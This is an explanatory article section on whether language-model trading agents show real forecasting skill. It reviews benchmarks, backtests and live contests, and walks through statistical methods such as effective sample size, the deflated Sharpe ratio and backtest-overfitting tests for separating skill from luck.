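An agent that keeps half its money in an index fund and half in cash loses about 10% in a year when the market falls 20%. It beats the market by 10 points without having forecast anything. Holding cash reflects forecasting skill only if the agent changes the amount at the right times. If the market rises 10% in one month and falls 10% in the next, an agent with a constant 50% in stocks ends roughly where it started. An agent that holds 80% in the first month and 20% in the second also averages 50%, but it gains about 6% because of its timing.

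Ignoring compounding, the part of a return that comes from the market is

average share in stocks × sum of market returns + sum of (share − average share) × market return.

The first term rewards anyone who holds stocks while they rise, and the second rewards correct forecasts of the market's direction. The rest of the return comes from the choice of stocks, minus costs.

### Ninety-one runs of six models

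Wang designed rta-bench-1, the benchmark described earlier, to separate these parts. The six models were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 5.5, and Meta's small Llama 3.2 3B. They traded in three periods: the rising market of January to November 2026, the falling market of 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020.

Each agent started with $100,000 and could hold up to ten of the 56 stocks, without borrowing or selling short. Its prompt included headlines and each stock's recent returns, distance from various moving averages and trading volume, but did not prescribe a trading style. Every trade cost 0.05% of its value, plus allowances for the overnight price gap and the size of the order. The GPT, Gemini and Llama agents traded each period with three random seeds, both with and without company names, while the Claude agents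 had only one seed. Including some repeats, there were 91 runs.

To separate exposure from alpha, Wang fitted a regression to each run's daily returns:

return − Treasury-bill return = α + β₁ × market + β₂ × size + β₃ × growth + β₄ × momentum + e.

The market factor is SPY's return above Treasury bills. Size is the return of small companies minus SPY's, and growth is the return of the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 index minus SPY's. Momentum is the return of the stock list's recent winners minus that of its recent losers. The regression assumes constant exposures, so a well-timed move into cash would tend to show up as alpha.

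None of the 91 alphas was statistically significant, and the largest t-statistic in either direction was 1.79. This alone is weak evidence against skill, because a typical run's alpha had a standard error of 7.2% a year and would have needed to be about 14% to be significant. The average alpha over all runs, −2.3% a year, is more informative. Its 95% interval, from −4.7% to 0.1%, includes almost no positive values.

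A single good model could still be hidden in that average. Sonnet 4.6 had the best record, with alphas of 1.8%, −0.5% and 3.6% in its blind runs, but it had only one blind run per period. Llama's average alpha in its blind runs fell from 7.7% in 2020 to −8.7% in 2026, which looks more like noise than skill.

Wang also calculated that exposures made up 78% of the median run's return, counting both gains and losses by their absolute size. The other 22% could therefore be a loss rather than profit from skill. For example, if exposures add 7 points to a return and alpha subtracts 2, the agent earns 5 points, and the exposure share is 7 ÷ (7 + 2) = 78%.

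In 2026, no model had an average return above 8.1% in its blind runs, while SPY gained 12.1%. The agents had only 57% of their money in stocks on average, which explains much of the shortfall. A simple trend-following rule that traded the same stocks using moving averages gained 19.0%. It also beat every agent in 2020, but not in 2022.

Rules in the prompt could change an agent's return without improving its forecasts. In a pilot with three models and a list of nine stocks and index funds, Wang added four risk rules, such as keeping at least 30% in cash when the market looked uncertain or weak. Returns rose by an average of 7.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to 14.5. Measured in summed daily returns, the gain was 9.0 points. The average share in stocks contributed 4.6 points, changes in that share 3.7 and the choice of stocks 1.0, so the higher returns were weak evidence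 that the rules made the models better at picking stocks. When Wang repeated the test with GPT-5.6 Luna and more seeds, the same rules lowered returns by an average of 7.5 points, and the interval again included zero.

#### Trades compared with random choices

The runs contained 9,101 purchases and sales, which are closer to direction forecasts than portfolio returns are. Wang counted a purchase as successful if the stock beat SPY over the next five trading days, and a sale as successful if the stock trailed SPY. By that measure, 50% of the decisions succeeded. The average decision lost 0.10%, with an interval from −0.30% to 0.09%.

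The stocks the agents sold beat SPY by 0.32% over the next five days, with a t-statistic of 2.2, and Wang concludes that the agents tended to sell too early. But the stock list consists of companies that later did well, so the sold stocks may have done about as well as the others on it.

Wang's comparison with random choices removes this problem. The test replaced each stock an agent traded with a random one from the same sector, keeping the day and direction of the trade the same. If an agent bought Nvidia, for example, the test bought another technology stock that day. It then calculated the average result across all the decisions in the run. Repeating this a thousand times showed how well random picks would have done.

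If the agents had no skill, their results would on average fall at the 50th percentile of these random versions. The actual average was the 54th. Seven of the 91 runs ranked above the 95th percentile and six below the 5th, while chance alone would put between four and five at each end. If some agents had been good at picking stocks, clearly more runs should have ranked at the top than at the bottom.

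This test doesn't measure an agent's skill in choosing sectors, so Wang also replaced the stocks in whole portfolios while keeping the daily weights. The agents' returns averaged the 48th percentile when the replacements came from the same sector and the 55th when they came from any sector, so any skill in choosing sectors was small.

#### Trading without headlines

The agents responded to good news. Among stocks they didn't already own, they bought 7.9% of those with good news about earnings or company forecasts, 3.3% of those with other good news and 1.6% of the rest. But the stocks with good earnings or forecast news beat SPY by only 0.31% over the five days after the next open, with a t-statistic of 0.9.

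To test whether the headlines helped, Wang reran GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash in two versions, one without headlines and one with real headlines attached to the wrong companies. Each version had 18 runs, and Wang compared each run with a normal run of the same model, period and seed. The brackets below contain 95% intervals.

| Change to the prompt | Effect on total return, in points | Effect on five-day return per decision, in points |
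|---|---|---|
| No headlines | −0.3 (−3.4 to +2.7) | +0.09 (−0.08 to +0.24) |
| Another company's headlines | −2.2 (−5.3 to +1.1) | +0.15 (−0.05 to +0.38) |

Neither change made a measurable difference, even though the agents had cited news as the reason for 29% of their decisions in the normal runs. The test can't rule out that headlines added up to about three points to returns. There was one sign that headlines reduced risk, since the worst five-day loss was 0.8 points larger without them. But no risk measure changed significantly when the agents saw the wrong companies' headlines, so the content of the news probably wasn't what protected them.

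When a stock they held had bad news, the agents sold it 31.4% of the time if they could see the headline and 31.2% of the time if they couldn't. Even without the headline, the prompt showed them that the price had fallen, which may have made the headline redundant.

These results don't extend to every agent. The models were mid-size at most, made decisions once a week, and had no tools or long-term memory. They read headlines about some of the largest US companies and could trade only at the next open. A stronger model that reads full filings of smaller companies, or one that trades within minutes of the news, might do better. Wang also notes that the results don't cover agents built around private data or a signal already shown to work.

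### FinMem and FinAgent over two decades

Many published trading agents beat the market in their developers' own tests, but those tests were small. FinMem, which gives a language model a layered memory of past events, was tested on five stocks over six months. FinAgent, which adds tools and the ability to read price charts, was tested on six stocks over six months. In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran both agents through FINSABER, a longer backtest they built.

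The first test covered four stocks from October 2022 to April 2023, the period in which FinMem's developers had reported success. The table shows total returns.

| Strategy | Tesla | Netflix | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | −20.5% | 43.1% | −13.3% | 21.2% |
| FinMem, as its developers reported | 61.8% | 36.4% | 4.9% | 23.3% |
| FinMem, rerun with GPT-4o-mini | 19.9% | 32.5% | 2.8% | −7.1% |
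| FinMem, rerun with GPT-4o | 5.3% | 16.2% | −20.1% | 12.8% |
| FinAgent, rerun | no trades | 41.2% | −6.1% | 21.4% |

When other researchers reran FinMem, its 61.8% gain shrank to 19.9% with one model and 5.3% with the other, though it still did much better than holding Tesla. Some of the gap could come from differences in set-up, because earlier papers often left out details such as trading costs. Even so, a result that changes this much in a rerun is a poor basis for trusting the system's forecasts.

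For the main test, Li, Kim and colleagues used data from 2004 to 2024. They selected stocks from the S&P 500 as it stood at the start of each test window, including companies that later left the exchange. One selection method picked five stocks at random, and others favoured recent winners or stocks with low volatility. The agents then traded each stock separately. The table shows average results for two of these methods.

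| Selection | Strategy | Annual return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five random stocks | Buy and hold | 6.7% | 0.32 |
| | FinMem | −0.1% | −0.25 |
| | FinAgent | 4.5% | 0.09 |
| Recent winners | Buy and hold | 9.9% | 0.38 |
| | FinMem | 3.6% | 0.03 |
| | FinAgent | 14.0% | 0.10 |

When the stocks were chosen at random, the agents' advantage disappeared. ARIMA, a standard statistical model that extrapolates from past values, also did better than both agents, with an annual return of 6.9% and a Sharpe ratio of 0.26. FinMem traded so often that commissions took five to nine times as large a share as they did for FinAgent.

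FinAgent's 14.0% return on recent winners is the main exception. Its alpha on those stocks was 6.6% a year, but the p-value was 0.35, so an agent without skill would often do as well by chance. The estimate is too imprecise to show whether FinAgent has an advantage with such stocks. In the low-volatility group, FinAgent's alpha was −0.2%, and FinMem's was negative in both groups.

Buy and hold had an advantage in the comparison of returns because stocks generally rose and the agents spent some of the time in cash. The alphas adjust for this and still provide no good evidence of skill. The agents probably had an advantage too, because GPT-4o's training data covered much of the test period, which makes their failure to beat buy and hold more telling. However, the study covers two older agents that decided when to buy or sell individual stocks, and current models may do better.

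### Ten models on the Chinese market

Newer models achieved much better returns in a test on Chinese stocks. In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had ten models trade stocks in the CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in mainland China, from January 2024 to April 10, 2026. The researchers come mainly from Tsinghua University and StepFun, the Chinese AI company behind Step-3.5-Flash, one of the ten models.

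The agents made trading decisions every day and traded at the next open, paying costs of 0.05% on purchases and 0.15% on sales. Their tools for screening and comparing stocks provided only prices, trading volumes and measures calculated from them. As in Wang's blind runs, the agents did not see the real stock names or dates. To test the disguise, the researchers gave ten models the same data and asked which stock and date it came from. No model got both right more than 1.5% of the time, even with five guesses at the stock and a margin of seven trading days for the date.

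Judged by each model's median run, five of the ten beat the index, which gained 36.9%. The best, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus, gained 85.3%. Before crediting the models with skill, Zhu and colleagues split their returns into market, style and stock selection. For each day, they estimated

stock's return = common return + sum of (style exposure × style return) + e.

The common return applies to every stock. Style exposures use data from before that day to measure characteristics such as momentum, volatility and how easily a stock trades. The remainder, e, is specific to the individual stock. The researchers then combined these parts according to what each agent held. The table shows the results in percentage points. They are averages over each model's runs, so the totals differ from the medians above.

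| Model | Total | Stock selection | Style | Common return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 70.3 | −0.7 | 29.2 | 41.8 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | 53.3 | −4.7 | 15.5 | 42.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.8 | 0.2 | 16.6 | 35.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 48.6 | −7.4 | 26.4 | 29.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.9 | −14.9 | 11.8 | 40.0 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 33.3 | −13.7 | 17.5 | 29.5 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 23.4 | −38.5 | 23.6 | 38.3 |
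| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.6 | −43.0 | 23.1 | 38.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 5.1 | −61.9 | 27.5 | 39.5 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | −23.7 | −77.8 | 22.0 | 32.1 |

The common return and style together account for 51.6 points of Claude's 51.8-point total return. For the other nine models, they add up to more than the total return because stock selection lost money. Qwen's total return was well above Claude's, but the gap came from the common return and style.

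The four models with the largest selection losses also traded the most. Their annual turnover was 73 to 101 times the size of the portfolio, compared with 14 to 44 times for the other six. Trading costs may therefore explain part of what looks like poor stock picking.

Zhu and colleagues describe the market and style returns as passive, but their split doesn't fully establish that. It uses each day's holdings, so if an agent forecast a rally in volatile stocks and bought them just before it, the gain would still count as style. Applying the formula at the start of this section to each style could separate a constant preference from good timing. Still, all ten models gained between 11.8 and 29.2 points from style, which suggests they shared preferences that happened to pay off. They particularly favoured volatile stocks that had recently moved.

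Conventional forecasting models, trained on price data from before the test, also did well. The best gained 86.6%, slightly more than Qwen's median run, and its largest fall from a peak was 7.4%, compared with 24.5% for Qwen. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer a language model for forecasting from prices alone. The agents saw no news or company reports, so the experiment doesn't test the reading skills that might give language models an advantage.

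### Live contests

In live contests, models cannot already know the outcomes, but most contests have been short. The best known is Alpha Arena, run by the start-up Nof1. According to *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade in real markets, with the same prompt and only numerical market data. The first contest, in cryptocurrencies, lasted just over two weeks in 2025.

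Qwen3 Max won with a profit of $2,232, and DeepSeek made $489, according to Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto*. Claude lost $3,081, Grok $4,531, Gemini $5,671 and ChatGPT $6,267. Together, the six accounts lost 28% of their money.

Nof1 blamed trading costs for much of the damage in early runs, because the agents traded too often and fees wiped out their small gains. Borrowing makes fees larger relative to the account. If an agent with $10,000 borrows to open a $100,000 position, a fee of 0.05% on the way in and again on the way out costs $100, or 1% of the account. After 30 such trades at unchanged prices, the account would have lost about 26% without the agent making a wrong forecast. But fees can't fully explain the contest's results, since Claude made only 38 trades, compared with Gemini's 238, and still lost 31%.

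Nof1 later ran a contest in US technology stocks (ThinkAdvisor, 2026, republishing Bloomberg). Eight models each received $10,000 for each of four two-week competitions. Nof1 told the models to act defensively in one competition and allowed high leverage in another. The accounts lost about a third of their combined capital, and only six of the 32 results were profitable. Grok 4.20 had the best result, in a competition where each model could see how its rivals were doing. It placed 158 trades there, while Qwen placed 1,418 under the same prompt.

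The 32 results aren't 32 independent tests, since all the models were trading similar stocks over short periods. The large differences in how often they traded also make it hard to tell bad forecasts from bad trading habits. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, thinks the models are good at research but bad at weighing the many things that move a share price. He told Bloomberg that models "can't really make money by themselves" and need elaborate software around them. Nof1 has an interest in that view, because its business is a system for building trading agents.

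The University of Hong Kong's business school ran a live currency-trading test called Agentic Trader. The school reported that Qwen again did best, gaining 9.9%, and DeepSeek did worst, losing 15.1%. Models that traded more or took more risk did not necessarily earn more.

Qwen models came first in Nof1's cryptocurrency contest, in the Hong Kong test and in the study by Zhu and colleagues. These wins may not reflect skill, because the versions and markets differed, and in the Chinese study Qwen's lead came from market and style exposure. Azhang described Qwen as comfortable taking large leveraged risks in the stock contest. In a short contest, a model that takes large risks is more likely to finish either first or last. DeepSeek was less consistent, coming second in cryptocurrencies and last in currencies.

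The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 trading contests. ThinkAdvisor reports that at least one model made money in every contest, but the median model made money in only two. When a contest has many entrants, a profitable winner is weak evidence of skill. If eight models each had a 30% chance of making money by luck, and their results were independent, at least one would make money 94% of the time.

Researchers have also built benchmarks that can run for longer than these contests. AI-Trader and Agent Market Arena, the latter introduced in *When Agents Trade* (2025), give agents live prices and news. StockBench instead replays daily prices, company data and news from a period of several months following the models' knowledge cutoffs. A drawback of live tests, as Wang points out, is that each trading day happens only once. A model released next year can't trade the days on which today's models were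 ranked, so its score will partly reflect different market conditions. StockBench can be repeated, but it covers only a short period in one market.

Language models have done better in live tests on company results than in those on prices. The investment firm Intelligent Alpha gives ten models filings, analysts' forecasts and call transcripts, and lets them search the web. In the fourth quarter of 2025, ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of earnings estimates 68% of the time. Like Samaya's earnings forecasts, this result doesn't show that the models could predict share prices.

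Results from public contests may understate what the best private systems can do. Jim Moran of Flat Circle expects the same agents to perform better inside a leading hedge fund, with its private research and faster trading. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, has not yet seen a trading bot with a lasting advantage, but thinks anyone who built one would keep quiet about it. The lack of a proven public winner is therefore weaker evidence about private systems than about chatbots and agents that anyone can use.

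## How many forecasts it takes to tell skill from chance

Someone who flips a coin to make 100 market calls will get at least 55 right about 18% of the time. A 55% hit rate on 100 forecasts is therefore weak evidence of skill, while the same rate on 10,000 independent forecasts would be overwhelming evidence.

To see how luck shrinks with the number of forecasts, count each correct forecast as 1 and each wrong one as 0. If the forecaster's true hit rate is p, a single result has a variance of p × (1 − p). The variances of independent results add up, so the number of correct forecasts out of n has a variance of n × p × (1 − p). Dividing the count by n turns it into a hit rate, with

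standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n).

For a forecaster with no skill and a true hit rate of 50%, the standard error of the measured hit rate is 5 percentage points after 100 forecasts, 2.5 points after 400 and 1 point after 2,500. Halving the standard error takes four times as many forecasts.

### Sample sizes and trading days

A test needs a pass mark that luck seldom reaches and real skill usually does. A common choice is a one-sided 5% test with 80% power: a forecaster without skill passes 5% of the time, and one with the skill in question passes 80% of the time. On a bell curve, the first condition puts the pass mark 1.645 standard errors above 50%. The second puts it 0.84 standard errors below the true hit rate p. Setting the two equal gives

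√n = (1.645 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p))) ÷ (p − 0.5).

For a true rate of 60%, the right-hand side is about 1.23 ÷ 0.1 = 12.3, so n is about 150 and the pass mark is 56.7%. The table converts the results into time for someone who makes one forecast per period, assuming 250 trading days a year.

| True hit rate | Independent forecasts needed | Daily forecasts | Weekly forecasts | Monthly forecasts |
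|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 150 | 7 months | 3 years | 13 years |
| 55% | 620 | 2.5 years | 12 years | 51 years |
| 52% | 3,900 | 15 years | 74 years | 320 years |

Verifying a 52% hit rate on the daily direction of one index would take 15 years, and companies stop using a language model long before then.

Short tests also exaggerate the skill of forecasters that pass. With one year of daily forecasts, the pass mark is 55.2%. A forecaster whose true hit rate is 52% has only about a 16% chance of passing, and if it passes, its measured rate is at least three points too high. Failing is also weak evidence of no skill, because most forecasters with a true rate of 52% would fail.

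The table assumes a baseline of 50%. If the market rises on 54% of days, showing that a 55% forecaster beats "always up" takes much longer. The two differ only on days when the forecaster predicts "down", so only those days count. In the made-up 1,000-day record from the earlier Pesaran–Timmermann example, the model predicted "down" 200 times and was right 105 times. That is 0.7 standard errors better than 50%, which is almost no evidence that the model beats "always up".

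### Effective sample size

Forecasting 50 stocks a day looks like a way to collect evidence 50 times as fast. It works only if the forecasts are right or wrong independently of one another. If m forecasts share a day and ρ is the average correlation between their results (right or wrong), then

effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

The effective sample size is the number of independent forecasts that would give the same standard error. With 50 stocks and a correlation of 0.1, each day's forecasts count as 8.5 independent ones. Adding more stocks helps little, since 500 would raise this to only 9.8 at the same correlation.

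An evaluator should estimate ρ from the record of right and wrong calls, not from share prices, because the correlation that matters is between hits. Fifty "up" calls on one day mostly succeed or fail together. But if a model calls 25 stocks "up" and 25 "down", a fall in the market helps the "down" calls and hurts the "up" calls, so the correlation between hits averages out near zero.

Long horizons cause a similar problem. Someone who makes a 20-day forecast every trading day makes 250 forecasts a year, but consecutive forecasts share 19 of their 20 days. A year contains only about 12 periods of that length that don't overlap.

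#### Ten games on the same 15 days

In the Crystal Ball experiment, where models saw the next day's front page before trading, the standard version of Claude was right 60.7% of the time. Ten 15-day games with one bet a day in each of two markets make 300 bets. If the bets were independent, the standard error would be 2.9 points and Claude's result would be 3.7 standard errors above 50%, which would almost never happen by chance.

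But those bets cover only 30 distinct combinations of day and market. With 30 independent outcomes, the standard error is 9.1 points, and the result is 1.2 standard errors above 50%. Stocks and bonds also mostly moved in opposite directions, so the number of independent outcomes is probably closer to 15, which would put the result 0.8 standard errors above 50%.

The bet sizes that Bell and colleagues publish confirm that repeating the game added little. In 23 of the 30 combinations, Claude bet in the same direction in all ten games, and it was right in 14 of those 23. Someone flipping a coin would get at least 14 of 23 right about 20% of the time, and playing the game another hundred times would barely change that probability.

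#### Thirty-five stocks over ten months

The Spanish study had new outcomes every month, but its 35 stocks were exposed to the same news each month. With the structured prompt, ChatGPT's monthly hit rate ranged from 34.3% to 71.4% and averaged 56.9%. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk present this range as a sign that the chatbot performs unevenly when nobody checks its work.

Most of the range would appear even if ChatGPT's true accuracy were the same every month. If the 35 results in a month were independent, a forecaster with a true rate of 56.9% would have a monthly standard error of 8.4 percentage points. Over ten months, the gap between its best and worst months would average about 26 points. The actual gap was 37 points, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time.

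A small correlation between the stocks' results is enough to make the gap ordinary, as the table shows.

| Correlation between results in the same month | Typical gap between best and worst month | Effective sample size | Standard error of the ten-month hit rate | Standard errors above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 points | 350 | 2.6 points | 2.6 |
| 0.03 | 37 points | 173 | 3.8 points | 1.8 |
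| 0.10 | 54 points | 80 | 5.5 points | 1.2 |

A correlation of 0.03 fits the observed gap best, though ten months are too few to estimate it precisely. At that correlation, the evidence that the hit rate is above 50% is suggestive, but the evidence that it is above the chance hit rate P* is much weaker. Judging from the F1 score for this combination of chatbot and prompt, P* could have been as high as 54.7%. The observed hit rate would then be 2.2 points above chance, which is less than one standard error in every row of the table.

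The same arithmetic applies to the study's claim that newer versions of the chatbots forecast better. DeepSeek's hit rate rose from 52.6% in the first part of the test to 58.5% in the second. If each part covered five months, or 175 stock outcomes, the difference between the two hit rates would have a standard error of about 5.3 points even if the outcomes were uncorrelated. The 5.9-point rise could easily be luck.

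Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk acknowledge that ten months give their tests little statistical power, and rely instead on the consistency of results across chatbots and prompts. That consistency is weaker evidence than it seems, because all four chatbots judged the same stocks in the same months, so a lucky month for one was likely to be lucky for the others.

### Market noise and model noise

Two kinds of luck affect a language model's record. Market noise comes from which events happened during the test. For example, a takeover bid or a surprise interest-rate cut can make a poor forecast come true. Model noise comes from randomness in the model's answers, which can change even when the market data stay the same.

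In rta-bench-1, Wang compared 54 pairs of runs that differed only in their random seed and found that their returns differed by 5.2 percentage points on average, a gap that is model noise. Reusing the seed didn't reduce the gap. In 24 pairs with the same model, period and seed, returns differed by 5.4 points on average, although small changes to the code may explain some of that. The seed determines the code names that hide the stocks' identities, but the model still picks its words at random.

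The six blind runs of GPT-5.6 Luna in 2026 gained 1.5%, 6.1%, 7.3%, 7.4%, 8.6% and 16.1%, while the index fund SPY gained 12.1%. A developer who had done only the 16.1% run could have reported that the agent beat the market by four percentage points.

If the two kinds of noise are independent, the average result of k runs over the same period has

standard error = √(market noise² + model noise² ÷ k).

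An average gap of 5.2 points between two runs implies a standard deviation of about 4.6 points for model noise, if returns follow a bell curve. Suppose market noise is 7 points a year. The standard error is then 8.4 points for one run, 7.3 for the average of five runs and 7.0 for the average of a hundred. Averaging more runs removes almost all the model noise but leaves the market noise, because every run trades through the same takeovers and rate cuts. Xu and colleagues note that extra reruns "do not create independent market histories", so only new trading days reduce the market noise.

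Reruns are still useful for comparing models. Two models that trade on the same days are exposed to some of the same market luck, and repeated runs show whether the difference between them exceeds the model noise. With a standard deviation of 4.6 points, detecting a true gap of three points takes about 29 runs of each model, at the same 5% significance level and 80% power as before. The result would apply only to the period tested.

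A ranking based on few runs may reflect only chance. If six equally good models ran once each, the best and worst would finish about 12 points apart on average. The gap in Wang's 2026 ranking was 8.7 points, and some of its averages came from several runs while others came from one. Wang reasonably concludes that a single run isn't enough to rank most of these models.

### Picking the best of many

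Suppose 20 people each flip a coin for 60 market calls. Any one of them has about an 8% chance of reaching a 60% hit rate, which takes 36 correct calls. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is

1 − (1 − 0.08)²⁰ ≈ 80%.

If a developer tests 20 prompts on 60 forecasts each and reports the best one, readers should expect a hit rate of about 60% even if none of the prompts has any skill. The simplest general correction, called the Bonferroni correction, keeps the chance of any false success in the whole group below 5% by dividing that 5% by the number of tests. Each of the 20 prompts then has to pass at the 0.25% level, which requires at least 42 correct calls out of 60, or 70%.

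Bell and colleagues tested seven model versions, and the best result was 67.9%, from the high-reasoning Claude. With 30 independent outcomes, that would be 2.0 standard errors above 50%. A single coin-flipper would score at least that high about 2.5% of the time, and the best of seven independent coin-flippers would do so about 16% of the time.

Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk tested 12 combinations of chatbot and prompt. With human correction, they report statistically significant excess returns for all four chatbots, though DeepSeek's are significant only at the 10% level. They use thresholds suited to large samples. With only ten months of returns, the 5% threshold for a t-statistic is 2.26 rather than 1.96, and the 10% threshold is 1.83. ChatGPT's 2.02 therefore misses the 5% threshold, and DeepSeek's 1.68 misses the 10% threshold. Gemini and Perplexity, at around 3, still pass both. A Bonferroni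 correction for 12 tests would raise the 5% threshold to about 3.8, above every result in the study, but it is too strict here because the 12 combinations forecast the same stocks and chance affected them in largely the same way. The results for Gemini and Perplexity are still some evidence of skill, but weaker evidence than the paper's significance levels suggest.

Developers can easily undercount their attempts. Xu and colleagues give the example of four prompts combined with three memory settings, which makes 12 configurations. Running each five times makes 60 runs. A developer who picks the configuration with the best average has chosen among 12 candidates, but one who picks the best single run has chosen among 60. Prompts dropped after disappointing early results also count as attempts.

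#### How high a Sharpe ratio luck can produce

*Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) calculates the Sharpe ratio to expect from the best of many worthless strategies. A Sharpe ratio measured over y years has a standard error of roughly 1 ÷ √y, or about 1 after one year. This closely matches Wang's data, in which the 95% interval for a run's Sharpe ratio was typically 3.9 wide, or about two standard errors on each side.

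Among N independent strategies whose true Sharpe ratio is zero, the best one is expected to show, after one year, a Sharpe ratio of about

M(N) = (1 − γ) × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e)).

Here Z⁻¹(x) is the value below which a share x of a standard normal distribution lies, γ is about 0.577 and e is about 2.718. The result is 1.57 for 10 strategies, 1.90 for 20 and 2.35 for 60.

For a test lasting y years, the expected maximum is M(N) ÷ √y. Bailey and colleagues use this to calculate a minimum length for a backtest. With five years of data, a researcher who tries more than 45 independent configurations should expect to find one with a Sharpe ratio of at least 1, even if none has any value.

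Tests of language models are much shorter when they use only dates after the knowledge cutoff. With half a year of data, the best of ten worthless prompts would have an annualized Sharpe ratio of about 2.2 by chance.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

*The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) presents a test for a strategy picked from many. The test corrects for the selection and for returns that don't follow a bell curve.

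The first step is to replace zero with a tougher benchmark, the Sharpe ratio that the luckiest of N worthless strategies would be expected to reach:

SR₀ = (standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across all trials) × M(N).

The second step measures how far the chosen strategy's Sharpe ratio, SR, lies above that benchmark:

DSR = Z((SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) ÷ √(1 − skewness × SR + (kurtosis − 1) ÷ 4 × SR²)).

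T is the number of returns. SR and SR₀ are per-period figures, so daily returns give daily values. Z converts the distance into a probability. Skewness is negative when large losses are more common than large gains, and kurtosis is high when extreme returns are frequent. Negative skewness and high kurtosis usually make a high Sharpe ratio less trustworthy.

The result is the probability that a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of SR₀ would have scored lower than the chosen one. A value above 0.95 passes a test at the 5% significance level.

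Suppose a trading agent has an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.0 over 250 days, and its returns follow a bell curve. If it was the only agent its developer tried, SR₀ is zero and the formula gives 0.98, which is strong evidence of skill. If it was the best of 20 prompts whose annual Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 1, SR₀ is 1.90 a year and the formula gives 0.54, so the same returns are almost no evidence of skill.

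The weakest part of the calculation is N, the number of independent trials. Twenty prompts that differ by a few words will mostly produce the same trades, so they may amount to three or four independent trials, and counting them as 20 makes the correction too large. Leaving out abandoned attempts makes it too small. Outsiders usually can't do the calculation because, as Xu and colleagues point out, it requires the spread of results across trials and the shape of the returns, which the tables of averages in the papers they reviewed don't provide.

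### The probability of backtest overfitting

Choosing the prompt with the best past results is useful only if that prompt tends to do well afterwards. *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) defines the probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) as the chance that the configuration (here, a prompt) with the best results on one set of data ranks below the median of all configurations on another.

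Their procedure works as follows:

1. Put the returns of every configuration in a table, with one row per day and one column per configuration.
2. Cut the rows into an even number of equal blocks. The paper suggests 16 for most cases.
3. Use half of the blocks to choose the best configuration, then find its rank among all configurations on the other half.
4. Repeat this for every way of splitting the blocks into halves. With 16 blocks there are 12,870 ways.
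5. The PBO is the share of splits in which the chosen configuration ranked below the median.

With four blocks, one for each quarter of a year, there are six splits. A developer would choose the best prompt on the first two quarters and check it on the last two, then choose on the first and third and check on the second and fourth, and so on. The score can be a hit rate instead of a Sharpe ratio.

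In one of the paper's examples, the chosen configurations always had Sharpe ratios between 1 and 3 on the data used to choose them. On the other half of the data, about 78% of their Sharpe ratios were negative, and the probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) was 74%. For a real investment strategy in the paper, only about 3% were negative.

Bailey and colleagues suggest rejecting a strategy whose PBO is above 5%. That rule can mislead because the PBO measures the reliability of the choice between configurations, not their value. If 12 prompts are useful and equally skilled, the best one in any half of the data is just the luckiest, so the PBO will be around 50%. But if 11 prompts lose heavily and one loses slightly, the PBO may be close to zero. The developer should also look at the share of test halves in which the chosen prompt loses money.

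The procedure also assumes that each configuration stayed the same throughout. Xu and colleagues note that a prompt revised in June in response to the spring's results can't be replayed on January's data as though it had existed then.

Both statistics correct for a search that has already happened. It is cleaner to settle on one model, one prompt and one scoring rule, and then collect new forecasts. Holding back part of the existing data is a weaker substitute, since the researcher often knows what markets did in that period and may test on the same data again after a poor result. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* praises the researchers Leinweber and Sisk, who presented a strategy at a conference and said they would publish its results on the following six months of data.

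### Clustering by day and block bootstrapping

An evaluator who has many forecasts per day can avoid estimating correlations by treating each day's hit rate as a single observation. Suppose a model forecasts 50 stocks on each of 100 days and is right 53% of the time. Treating the 5,000 forecasts as independent gives a standard error of 0.7 points, so the result seems to be 4.2 standard errors above 50%. But if the daily hit rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of their average is 20 ÷ √100 = 2 points, and the result is only 1.5 standard errors above 50%. The 5,000 forecasts then give about as much precision as 620 independent ones.

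If the number of forecasts varies from day to day, the evaluator can calculate the standard error of the hit rate by adding up each day's deviations from the overall hit rate, squaring the daily totals, summing the squares, taking the square root and dividing by the total number of forecasts. Wang clusters decisions by day in this way and also adjusts for overlapping return periods.

Clustering by day assumes that one day's results are independent of the next day's. They may not be, since a model can hold the same mistaken view of a stock for weeks and forecasts over long horizons overlap. Block bootstrapping allows for this by estimating the uncertainty from stretches of consecutive days:

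1. Choose a block length, such as 20 trading days. It should be at least as long as the forecast horizon.
2. Draw a random starting day from the record and copy that day and the next 19, with all their forecasts and outcomes.
3. Keep drawing blocks, allowing repeats, until the artificial record is as long as the real one.
4. Calculate the score on the artificial record, including its baseline. This could be the hit rate minus P*, or the difference between two models on the same days.
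5. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the scores form an approximate 95% interval.

Drawing single days at random breaks up runs of good and bad forecasts, which makes the interval too narrow. Drawing longer blocks of days preserves those runs but leaves fewer blocks to draw from. A year of data contains only 12 full blocks of 20 days, too few for a trustworthy interval. The evaluator should therefore try several block lengths and be suspicious of a result that holds for only one.

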